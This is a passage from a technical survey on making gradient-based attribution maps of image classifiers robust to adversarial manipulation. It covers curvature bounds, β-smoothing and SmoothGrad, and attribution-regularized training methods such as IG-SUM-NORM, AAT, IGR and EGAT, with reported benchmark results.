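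The one-unit model has a nonzero Hessian, but its map never changes direction, so the Hessian alone is not quite the right measure. Dombrowski and colleagues found a better one in differential geometry. Let $F$ be the network's output for the winning class. The inputs with the same output, $F(x) = c$, form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. An attacker who keeps the output constant ends on the same surface as the original image. If the gradient points in a very different direction there, the surface must bend between the two points.

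Rescaling the gradient to length 1 gives $n(x) = \nabla F(x)/\|\nabla F(x)\|$. The principal curvatures of the surface on which $F$ is constant are the rates at which $n$ turns as a point moves along the surface, one for each of $d-1$ perpendicular directions. On a sphere of radius 2, they are all ½. One calculates them by restricting the Hessian to directions within the surface and dividing by the length of the gradient. For the one-unit model, the surface is the flat plane on which $w^\top x$ is constant, so every principal curvature is zero.

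Their Theorem 1 then bounds the change in the map between two points $p$ and $p_0$:

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value nearby, and $d_g$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route between the two points along the surface. The theorem assumes that

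- the network uses softplus activations with sharpness $\beta$;
- both points lie on the same surface, within a ball that contains a single connected piece of it;
- the gradient on that piece is never shorter than some positive $c$.

The first inequality holds because $n$ turns by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ per unit of distance travelled. The second holds because the Hessian of a softplus network is at most $\beta$ times a constant computed from the sizes of the layers' weights. Dividing that constant by $c$ gives $C$.

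In the two-unit example, the theorem gives a tight bound when $\beta = 1$ but not a useful one when $\beta = 100$. With $\beta = 1$, the maximal curvature is about 0.353 and the route along the surface is about 0.141 long, so the map can change by at most 0.050, which matches the actual change. With $\beta = 100$, the straight line between the two inputs is still 0.141 long, but $f$ drops from 0.050 to 0.014 halfway along it, so the route along the surface has to go around and is about 0.163 long. The maximal curvature is about 19.5, which gives a bound of 3.2, even though two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. The actual change is 1.4.

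Real networks are likely to be in the second situation. $C$ contains products of weight sizes over all the layers, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that bounds of this kind are rarely tight. For a ReLU network $\beta$ is infinite and there is no bound at all. Nor does the theorem cover IG, or an attack that lets the output drift slightly. Its use is in the direction it points: a lower $\beta$ tightens the limit on what an attacker can do. (Curvature also affects how far explanations shift when developers retrain a model on new data, according to Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*.)

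Without dividing by the length of the gradient, a network can appear less curved just because its output is smaller. If the output halves everywhere, the gradient and the Hessian halve too, but the rescaled maps are identical. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for networks with robust predictions, which tend to have small gradients and therefore small Hessians. The paper measures curvature as $\|H\|/(\|\nabla f\| + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a single softplus unit, this measure is never more than $\beta$.

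### Smoothing the explanation and leaving the network alone

If sharp activations make explanations fragile, a developer can compute the attribution map from a copy of the network that has the same weights but replaces ReLU with the smoother softplus function, with $\beta$ around 1. Dombrowski and colleagues call this β-smoothing. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions, so they don't change.

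Lowering $\beta$ restored the original explanation of a manipulated image for all six attacked attribution methods. This is a weak test, because the attacker hadn't planned for smoothing. The researchers therefore also ran 100 targeted attacks directly against the smoothed maps. The smoothed maps ended up much less similar to the attacker's target than unsmoothed maps did, even though the changes to the images were as visible or slightly more visible.

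SmoothGrad gave similar protection, and Theorem 2 offers a reason. For a single unit, averaging the ReLU gradient over noisy inputs gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla\,\mathrm{relu}(w^\top(x - \varepsilon))\big] = \nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w^\top x)$$

Only the noise's component along $w$ matters, and it must follow the bell-shaped density $\beta/(e^{\beta\varepsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2})^2$. The proof is short for one input with a weight of 1. ReLU's slope is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is the probability that the noisy input is positive. At $x = 0.01$ and $\beta = 100$, that probability is 0.73, which is also the slope of softplus at that point.

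The density is close to a normal distribution, so SmoothGrad with many samples does nearly the same thing as β-smoothing. The theorem holds only for one layer, so for deeper networks Dombrowski and colleagues rely on the observation that the two kinds of map look alike. β-smoothing takes less compute because it needs one forward and one backward pass, where SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Wang and colleagues show that, for networks of any depth, averaging the gradient of $f$ over Gaussian noise gives the exact gradient of $f$ blurred by that noise. If $|f|$ never exceeds $B$, the smoothed map changes by at most $2B/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance, so doubling the noise $\sigma$ cuts the limit to a quarter. They attacked maps for 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs, and for 1,000 from ImageNet. SmoothGrad and a variant with uniform noise withstood the attacks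 better than plain gradients and IG on most measures, most clearly on ImageNet.

Smoothing can go too far. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of softplus approaches ½ everywhere and the smoothed copy of the network becomes linear. Its gradient map for a given class is then the same for every image, which Yeh and colleagues would call a vacuous explanation.

The softened copy may also behave very differently from the original network. In the two-unit example, replacing $\beta = 100$ with $\beta = 1$ changes the output at (0.05, −0.05) from 0.05 to 1.39. Softplus returns $\log(2)/\beta$ at zero, where ReLU returns 0. Srinivas and colleagues show that this error grows with depth, so that an input of zero becomes $\log(n+1)/\beta$ after $n$ softplus functions in a row.

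This may help to explain a result in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, which replaced the activations of trained networks with smoother ones and then tested the networks. The attribution maps of a ResNet-50 became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, fell from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing. A vision transformer's accuracy fell less, from 67% to 59%. β-smoothing uses the smoothed copy of a network only for explanations, not predictions, so users wouldn't see any loss of accuracy, even though the stable explanation they see could come from a network that classifies no better than chance.

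### Is the method or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues think the network causes the fragility. The maps before and after an attack are both correct, since each gives the score's sensitivity at its own input. They differ because the network's behaviour changes sharply between the two inputs.

Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and their results support these claims. They also found that plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks show recognisable structure, such as the outline of a goblet, even without smoothing.

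The opposing view, which goes back to the reasoning behind SmoothGrad, is that if a fluctuating gradient means little at a single point, a method that reports only that value is a poor one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) calls such fluctuation a convincing explanation of why gradient maps look noisy.

Each side is right about a different size of change. In the two-unit network with $\beta = 100$, the gradient for $x_2$ at (0.05, −0.05) is 0.007. If we raise $x_2$ by 0.1, the distance it moves in the attack, this gradient predicts that $f$ will rise by 0.0007, but it actually rises by 0.05. The gradient of the smooth copy, 0.488, predicts a rise of 0.049. If we raise $x_2$ by only 0.01, the output rises by 0.0001. The original gradient predicts 0.00007, while the copy's prediction is about 40 times too high. Anyone who wants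 to know what visible changes to an image would do therefore has good reason to prefer the smoothed map. Ghorbani's defence of the gradient is correct but doesn't help them much.

The choice of output can also make an explanation fragile. Softmax gives the same probabilities if we add any function $h(x)$ to every logit, because the extra factor cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla h$, so a logit map can vary sharply because of a function that has no effect on the prediction. Srinivas and colleagues use gradients of the loss for this reason. This sensitivity to $h$ is a flaw in the common practice of explaining logits, but it doesn't explain why the same practice gives stable maps on robust networks.

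Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, ask whether the grain in raw gradient maps is noise. They trained otherwise identical networks with activations of different sharpness $\beta$, using ten random seeds on each dataset, and measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps, which is higher when the grain is finer. The frequency rose with $\beta$, which suggests that the grain is a real property of the trained network and that smoothing hides it.

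To measure how much a method hides, they define an explanation gap between a network $f$ and the smoother function $\tilde f$ that the method in effect explains:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx$$

In practice $\tilde f$ is usually not available, so the change in average frequency serves as a stand-in. For a ReLU network on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. This measure is far from neutral, because the raw gradient is used as the ground truth and so gets a perfect score by definition. The stand-in is also crude, because two quite different maps can have the same average frequency. IG, for example, has a gap of only 0.007, even though IG and the gradient measure different things.

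In one example from Bansal and colleagues, averaging over more noisy copies of the input made the SmoothGrad map of an ordinary ResNet resemble the map of an adversarially trained ResNet that had made a different prediction. A user might take the smoothed map as an explanation of the ordinary ResNet, even though it fits the adversarially trained one about as well.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model has robust explanations without losing faithfulness. For other models, smoothing makes the explanation strictly more robust but can make it less faithful, which they prove for SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improves both properties. These findings are compatible because smoothing doesn't always reduce faithfulness,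 and because infidelity depends on the size of the perturbations that the tester chooses.

Attributing fragility to the network rather than the explanation method therefore has a practical advantage, whether or not the gradient is a good explanation. Smoothing the method makes explanations more stable, but they then describe a different function. A network that is already smooth doesn't need this substitute. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the Imagenette network with a soft activation from the start, its raw gradient maps had an average frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network, and they were exact gradients of the network that made the predictions.

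## Training that penalises changes in the attribution

To get stable maps of the network itself, rather than of a softened copy, a developer has to train the network differently. The most direct way is to add the map's instability to the training loss. Chen and colleagues did this in 2019 with Robust Attribution Regularization, the method that produced the steadier windflower maps. Most later methods keep its structure but use a different map, measure of change, or way of finding the altered image.

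### The penalty

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the training loss is

$$\rho(x,y;\theta) = \ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ is integrated gradients applied to the loss instead of a logit, with a path that starts at the training image $x$ instead of a black image and ends at a neighbour $x'$. Each entry is one pixel's contribution to the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$. The size function $s$ turns these entries into a single number.

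This penalty is a stand-in for the change in the map that a user would see, which is the quantity that an attribution attack increases. The two can differ. For the function $x_1x_2$ and a black baseline of (0, 0), the IG map is (½, ½) at the point (1, 1) and (1, 1) at the point (1, 2), so each score rises by ½. But IG along the line from (1, 1) to (1, 2) is (0, 1), because only $x_2$ changes. Completeness guarantees that both lists add up to the same total, here 1, but not that they agree feature by feature.

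### Adversarial training as a special case

Suppose that $s$ simply adds up the entries and $\lambda = 1$. By completeness, the entries of $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, so

$$\rho(x,y;\theta) = \ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x')$$

which is the loss that Mądry and colleagues minimise in adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore puts some limit on attributions without ever computing one.

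The limit is weak, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose the loss near the origin is $0.2 + 0.1\tanh(100(x_1 - x_2))$ and each feature can move by 0.3. No neighbour raises the loss by more than 0.1, so adversarial training has little to correct. But the gradient at the origin is (10, −10), and it stays the same if both features increase by the same amount. Moving to (0.3, 0.3) therefore gives contributions of 3 and −3, which sum to zero. If $s$ sums absolute values instead (the 1-norm), the penalty is at least 6.

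This example depends on a sharp bend in the loss. If the loss were linear inside the box, the worst neighbour would move every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no terms in the sum would cancel, and the sum and the 1-norm would have the same maximum, $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_1$. To first order, both penalties therefore limit the size of the gradient but not how much its direction changes.

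*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same 1-norm penalty on the gradient from adversarial training inside an L-infinity box. The paper uses this to explain why the saliency maps have only a few bright pixels, since penalties of this type tend to push many entries to zero.

For one-layer networks, Chen and colleagues prove that the two objectives coincide exactly. Let the loss be $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $y$ is 1 or −1 and $g$ is differentiable, convex and never decreasing, as in logistic regression. With the 1-norm and $\lambda = 1$, the robust attribution loss becomes

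$$g\big(-y\,w^\top x + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

which is also the adversarial training loss. The reason is that each feature's contribution is a fixed share of the change in the loss, $w_i\Delta_i/(w^\top\Delta)$ for a step $\Delta = x' - x$. Because $g$ is convex, its average slope is highest at the corner of the box where every feature raises the loss, and there all the shares are positive. It is a modest result for explanations, since no attack can turn the saliency map of a one-layer model anyway.

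### The attack step and the gradient step

For deep networks, Chen and colleagues trained with two versions of the loss, both using the 1-norm. IG-NORM adds the penalty to the loss on the original image:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\max_{x'}\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1$$

IG-SUM-NORM adds it to the adversarial training loss:

$$\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x') + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\big\}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the sharpness of softplus.)

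Each update has two steps. In the attack step, the program holds the network fixed and runs PGD on the image to find a neighbour $x^*$ that makes the term inside the maximum large. In the gradient step, it holds $x^*$ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss.

IG is computed from first derivatives, so both steps need second derivatives. The attack step differentiates the gradient again with respect to the pixels, and the gradient step differentiates it with respect to the weights. This takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, the attack step took 40 PGD steps and approximated the integral with 10 segments, so each training image required differentiating 400 input gradients. The gradient step used 50 segments. Chen and colleagues used fewer segments in the attack step because that step took most of the training time.

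In ReLU networks, the attack step can also miss changes in the attribution, because the derivatives PGD uses don't reflect the jumps in the gradient at the borders between linear regions.

### What the penalty gained, and what it cost

The tests covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower). Chen and colleagues used Ghorbani's method to attack the IG maps for correctly classified images, then compared the maps before and after. "Attacked accuracy" below means accuracy on images altered by PGD to change the label. The top-k figures use $k=1000$ for Flower and $k=100$ for the rest.

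| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 46.61% | 0.1758 | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 62.56% | 0.2422 | 98.40% | 92.47% |
| | IG-NORM | 71.36% | 0.2841 | 98.74% | 81.43% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 72.45% | 0.3111 | 98.34% | 88.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 39.01% | 0.4610 | 90.86% | 0.01% |
| | Adversarial | 46.12% | 0.6251 | 85.73% | 73.01% |
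| | IG-NORM | 59.22% | 0.6171 | 85.13% | 65.95% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 72.08% | 0.6747 | 85.44% | 70.26% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 54.16% | 0.6790 | 98.57% | 21.05% |
| | Adversarial | 68.85% | 0.7520 | 97.59% | 83.24% |
| | IG-NORM | 74.81% | 0.7555 | 97.02% | 75.24% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 74.04% | 0.7684 | 95.68% | 77.12% |
| Flower | Ordinary | 8.12% | 0.4978 | 86.76% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 55.87% | 0.7784 | 83.82% | 41.91% |
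| | IG-NORM | 64.68% | 0.7591 | 85.29% | 24.26% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 66.33% | 0.7974 | 82.35% | 47.06% |

IG-SUM-NORM beats adversarial training on both measures of attributional robustness on all four datasets. But on Flower, adversarial training alone accounts for most of the improvement, raising the top-k intersection from 8.12% to 55.87%. IG-SUM-NORM adds another 10 points to the intersection, but only 0.02 to Kendall's correlation. On that second measure, IG-NORM does slightly worse than adversarial training on Flower and Fashion-MNIST.

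IG-SUM-NORM lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 5.4 points compared with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers it by a similar amount, so the attribution penalty itself accounts for at most about 2 points. The Flower figures are rough because the test set has only 136 images, and the drop from 86.76% to 82.35% is a difference of six images.

Training with IG also stabilised plain saliency maps. On Flower, their top-k intersection was 6.72% with ordinary training, 54.10% with adversarial training and 65.59% with IG-SUM-NORM. Fashion-MNIST was the only dataset where IG-SUM-NORM scored lower than adversarial training, at 54.91% against 58.37%.

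Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with ten different numbers of segments in the gradient step, from 10 to 100, and the top-k intersection ranged from 59.70% to 71.36%. The table reports the highest figure, from 50 segments, which is a reason for caution because it shows the gain over adversarial training at its largest. The lowest figure came from 100 segments, which should approximate the integral best, and it is below the 62.56% of adversarial training. The other nine runs beat adversarial training, so the gain is probably real.

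### The penalty that would not go down

When training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, while the 1-norm of the IG term was still between 10 and 20. Since $\lambda$ was 1, most of the total loss was a penalty that training had failed to reduce.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, and in their experiments training became very unstable as depth increased. Alternatively, the architecture may be unsuited to stable attributions, whatever the training method. Raising the weight did not help, because training failed to converge when $\lambda$ or $\beta$ was too large. These results therefore don't show how stable the maps could become if the optimisation worked properly.

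### Other maps and other distances

The method doesn't depend on IG or the 1-norm. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, leave both open:

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} d\big(A(x'),\,A^t(x)\big)$$

The attribution method $A$ and the dissimilarity measure $d$ can be any smooth functions. The target map $A^t$ is normally the map of the unaltered image, though a developer could supply a preferred one. A second version moves the loss $\ell(x',y)$ inside the maximum, so that a single attack is chosen both to raise the loss and to change the map. With $\lambda = 0$, this version is adversarial training. The first version becomes IG-NORM if the baseline of IG is $x$ itself, since the IG map from $x$ to $x$ is zero everywhere.

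Ivankay and colleagues then chose a black baseline for both maps, so their penalty applies to the maps people look at. They measure dissimilarity as $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. They named the first version AAT and the second AdvAAT.

AAT shows that a network can have stable maps and extremely fragile predictions. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, it raised the top-k intersection from 0.08 to 0.91 and cost less than one point of accuracy (89.1% to 88.4%). But PGD still flipped almost every label, leaving an attacked accuracy of 0.02%. AdvAAT's maps were about as stable, at 0.90, and its attacked accuracy was 61.1%, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 80.2%. Adversarial training reached 0.81, so robust predictions bring a good deal of attributional robustness, while the reverse hardly holds. (AAT was not always so cheap. On CIFAR-10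 it lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 73.7%.)

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so they can't guide an attack on its attributions. Ivankay and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus during the attack, but only when computing the second derivatives, and leave the attribution map itself unchanged. The measured robustness then depends on how sharp the softplus is. At extreme sharpness values, the second derivatives vanish, the attack fails, and a fragile network looks robust.

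Ivankay and colleagues used fairly weak attacks in their evaluation, with only seven steps and the same settings as in training. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, tested AdvAAT on MNIST with 200 steps and measured a top-k intersection of 52% and a Kendall correlation of 0.38, compared with the 77% and 0.73 that Ivankay and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different networks and values of $k$, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

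Ivankay and colleagues also found that the random initial weights can strongly affect how robust the attributions are. They trained the same MNIST network with seven common ways of drawing those weights. With adversarial training, all seven networks classified about 99% of the digits correctly, but the top-k intersection of their saliency maps ranged from 0.11 to 0.40. With AAT, the range was 0.30 to 0.39. Many differences between published methods are smaller than the 0.29 spread under adversarial training, so a comparison based on a single training run per method is weak evidence.

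### Treating pixels and classes differently

The 1-norm gives a change of 0.1 the same weight on an important pixel as on an irrelevant one, and IG-NORM does not use the attributions for other classes. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) adds a separate term for each problem.

The first term concerns classes. For an altered image, they compute one IG map for the true class and one for the most probable wrong class. A softmax over the pixels turns each map into a distribution, $P_{\text{true}}$ or $P_{\text{wrong}}$, whose entries add up to one. With $U$ for the distribution that gives every pixel equal weight, the term is

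$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CACR}} = \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{true}})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two distributions differ. Suppose an image has four pixels, the true-class map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the wrong-class map is flat. The term is then −0.43. If the two maps trade places, it is +0.43. Training therefore concentrates the evidence for the true class on a few pixels and spreads out the evidence for its rival.

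The second term penalises the change in each pixel's score. Let $A_i$ be the pixel's IG score on the original image and $\Delta A_i$ the change. If the change has the opposite sign to the score, the penalty is $|\Delta A_i|$. If it has the same sign, the penalty is $|A_i\,\Delta A_i|$. A pixel with a score of 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.1 if its score falls by 0.1, but only 0.04 if it rises by 0.1. For a pixel that starts at 0.05, the penalty for the same rise is 0.005. Sarkar and colleagues compute $\Delta A$ as the IG from $x$ to $x'$ and equate it with the difference between the two black-baseline maps. The $x_1x_2$ example shows that the two have the same total but can differ at individual pixels.

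They add both terms to the loss on the altered image. They find that image with much the same attack as IG-SUM-NORM, but leave out the class term because it would need another IG calculation at every step. Training took at most 20% to 25% longer than Chen's method. The top-k intersection rose from 66.33% to 69.50% on Flower, from 72.45% to 81.00% on MNIST, from 72.08% to 81.50% on Fashion-MNIST and from 74.04% to 77.15% on GTSRB. Accuracy was slightly higher on all four. Removing either added term lowered the scores a little on the three datasets where they tried it.

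The class term assumes that a good explanation is concentrated in a small area. This suits a photograph of one flower but seems less suitable for a disease that shows up as a faint change across a whole scan. A network trained this way might rely, or appear to rely, on too small an area of the scan.

The network's architecture may matter more than the penalty. On Flower, adversarial training alone scored 80.84% with a larger residual network, WRN-28-10, while the new terms reached only 69.50% with the smaller one. With the larger network, the gradient-alignment method ART scored 79.84% and adding the new terms gave 95.50%. The training settings also changed between the two experiments, so the larger network may not account for all of the improvement.

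### Penalising the angle

Researchers usually report top-k intersection or Kendall's correlation, which depend only on the order of the scores. Neither works directly as a training loss, because the order changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. The 1-norm of the difference between two attribution maps is a poor substitute, because it measures how much the scores change rather than whether their order changes.

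| New map | 1-norm distance | Cosine similarity | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 2) | 6 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 4 | 0.71 | −1 |

By the 1-norm, the map that reverses the order is closer to the original than the map that merely doubles every score. Cosine similarity ranks the two correctly, so Wang and Kong penalise the angle between the maps:

$$\ell(x',y) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\,\mathrm{IG}(x'))\big)$$

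They call the penalty the integrated gradients regularizer (IGR) and support it with a theorem. Suppose we change a map in steps, each of which swaps two scores or shrinks one. If every step lowers the map's cosine similarity to a reference map, its expected Kendall correlation with the reference does not rise. The theorem requires non-negative scores, which IG scores often aren't. It also averages over random reference maps, so the two measures can still differ widely for a single pair of maps. The five-feature example at the start had a cosine similarity of 0.93 and a Kendall correlation of 0.2.

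IGR also has a simple effect inside a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps only when a unit switches on or off. For a one-layer network with random weights, Wang and Kong show that the cosine similarity of two IG maps is approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{active for both } x \text{ and } x')}{\sqrt{P(\text{active for } x)\,P(\text{active for } x')}}$$

so raising it means keeping the same units active for both images. They measured this ratio in their trained networks, and IGR raised it on every dataset.

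To save time, they reuse the altered images from adversarial training instead of searching for the one that changes the attribution map most. This is a compromise, because the image that raises the loss most may change the map only a little.

IGR's results depend on which form of adversarial training it is combined with. TRADES, one such form, penalises the difference between the network's predictions on the original and altered images. The top-k intersections were as follows.

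| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-SUM-NORM | 41.53% | 57.27% | 78.70% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.35% | 32.00% | 72.21% |
| The same with IGR | 33.40% | 53.36% | 73.37% |
| TRADES | 36.37% | 57.01% | 78.28% |
| TRADES with IGR | 56.13% | 80.62% | 80.26% |

Adding IGR to TRADES helped a lot on the two simpler datasets but added only 2 points on CIFAR-10. It did not reduce accuracy there, though TRADES had already reduced it through adversarial training. With standard adversarial training, IGR did not help on MNIST and lowered ordinary accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 89.75% to 80.98%. MNIST was also the dataset where IGR barely changed which units stayed active (the ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.43), which fits the explanation above.

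IGR did better in a later test by the same researchers. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) limited the total Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel. The top-k intersection of IG maps was 0.47 for an ordinary network, 0.71 for IG-NORM and 0.84 for IGR. Smoothing the ordinary network's maps raised its score only to 0.53.

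Cosine similarity is still only a proxy for the ranking. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) targets the ranking more directly with R2ET, a training method that maximises "ranking explanation thickness", which measures how robustly the most important features keep their places. In its experiments, attacks aimed at the ranking manipulated explanations more effectively than earlier attacks based on distance.

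### Why an unnormalised distance misleads

The table of three-feature maps shows that scale can distort a comparison. The problem is worse during training, because the network can lower the penalty by changing its scale. Joo, Jeong and colleagues prove this in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* for the Euclidean distance between two gradients, $\|\nabla g(x+\delta) - \nabla g(x)\|_2$, where $g$ is the logit of the true class.

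Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 0.1 cuts the penalty on attribution changes by 90% without changing the predicted class or the rescaled attribution maps. An attacker can still change the maps as easily as before. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling any single layer this way has the same effect.

Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the gradient as well as by steadying it. Shrinking the logits does this, but only up to a point, because smaller logits make the network less confident and raise the ordinary loss. The same objection applies to IG-NORM, which to first order penalises the size of the gradient.

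Joo and colleagues therefore use a cosine distance, $\tfrac12(1-\cos)$, between the two gradients. Rescaling the last layer leaves it unchanged. For a small step of length $\epsilon$ in any direction, they show that it is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|H\|_F + O(\epsilon^2)}{\|\nabla g(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

where $\|H\|_F$ is the overall size of the Hessian. Making the Hessian small is therefore not enough if the gradient shrinks with it, which is the problem that Srinivas and colleagues raised about measuring curvature.

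The cosine alone leaves the length of the gradient free to vary. It might fall almost to zero at the edge of the box, and just beyond the edge the gradient could point the opposite way. Joo and colleagues therefore keep both penalties:

$$\ell(x,y) + \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\lambda_{1}\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\nabla g(x+\delta),\nabla g(x))\big) + \lambda_{2}\,\|\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)\|_2\Big]$$

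The perturbation $\delta$ is random, so training needs no attack step. The method draws one $\delta$ per image at each update and replaces ReLU with a smooth softplus. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 4.1 times as long as with the ordinary loss, compared with 26 times for ART. The shorter training time made it practical to train on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

Two of their measures show what the cosine adds. The first is the average cosine similarity between gradient maps before and after random noise is added. For the second, they attack an image so that its map shifts toward the border, then reveal the original pixels on a blank image in the attacked map's order. The score is the average probability of the correct class, in per cent, and it stays high if the attacked map still ranks useful pixels early.

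| ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | Similarity under noise | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 79.0% | 0.790 | 29.8 |
| Hessian penalty | 78.9% | 0.830 | 33.6 |
| Euclidean penalty | 78.0% | 0.913 | 35.4 |
| Euclidean and cosine | 78.0% | 0.942 | 37.0 |

The combined penalty does best, though the Euclidean penalty accounts for most of the gain. The loophole is a real theoretical problem, but fixing it brought only a modest further improvement in this experiment.

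The cosine penalty can also fail in a way that the first measure does not detect. When Joo and colleagues weighted it too heavily, the network produced maps that highlighted the edges of the picture whatever the input. These maps were extremely stable under noise, but revealing pixels in the order the maps ranked them did little to restore the correct prediction.

### Recent versions

Cost remains the main practical objection. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* calls explicit penalties computationally expensive and gets its stability from ordinary training dynamics at negligible extra cost. Others keep the penalty and make it cheaper. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, a different group from the one behind Robust Attribution Regularization, use Grad-CAM maps, which are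 much coarser than pixel-level IG. Their method, EGAT, includes the term

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \lambda_4\,\|A(x) - A(x')\|_2$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities and $A$ is the Grad-CAM map. As in IGR, the altered image $x'$ comes from an ordinary attack on the prediction. The distance between the maps is unnormalised, so a network could again lower it partly by shrinking the scores.

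EGAT also pulls the map toward a mask of relevant regions, because penalising change doesn't ensure that the map highlights the right ones. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them would incur no penalty if its map highlighted the grass every time. The full method raised accuracy under attack by 37% over competing methods and added 16% to training time. These figures cover all the terms together, so they don't show how much the penalty on map changes contributed.

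## Training smoother networks

The penalties described so far are slow because they require computing attributions at almost every training step. If curvature makes explanations fragile, a developer can train for low curvature instead, without computing attributions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, by Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, compares several ways of doing this. The one that requires the least computation is raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. On Imagenette, this worked about as well as any other method they tried.

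### Smooth activations from the start

Training with softplus from the start avoids the mismatch in β-smoothing, where one network makes the prediction and another supplies the explanation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that explanations become more robust with this training, and also with weight decay, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. Both results fit Dombrowski's bound on the change in a map, a bound that grows with $\beta$ and the weights.

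To make small values of $\beta$ usable, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), subtract the offset of softplus at zero, $\log(2)/\beta$, and call the result centred softplus:

$$s_0(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{\beta z}}{2}$$

This activation function equals 0 at $z = 0$ for any $\beta$, and it approaches the line $z/2$ as $\beta$ shrinks toward 0. The network can therefore learn $\beta$ along with its weights and become nearly linear without its outputs diverging.

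### Penalising the gradient or the worst case

One could also add the norm of the input Hessian to the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million, and *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* describes computing the penalty exactly as very time-consuming. One could instead estimate the norm or penalise only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

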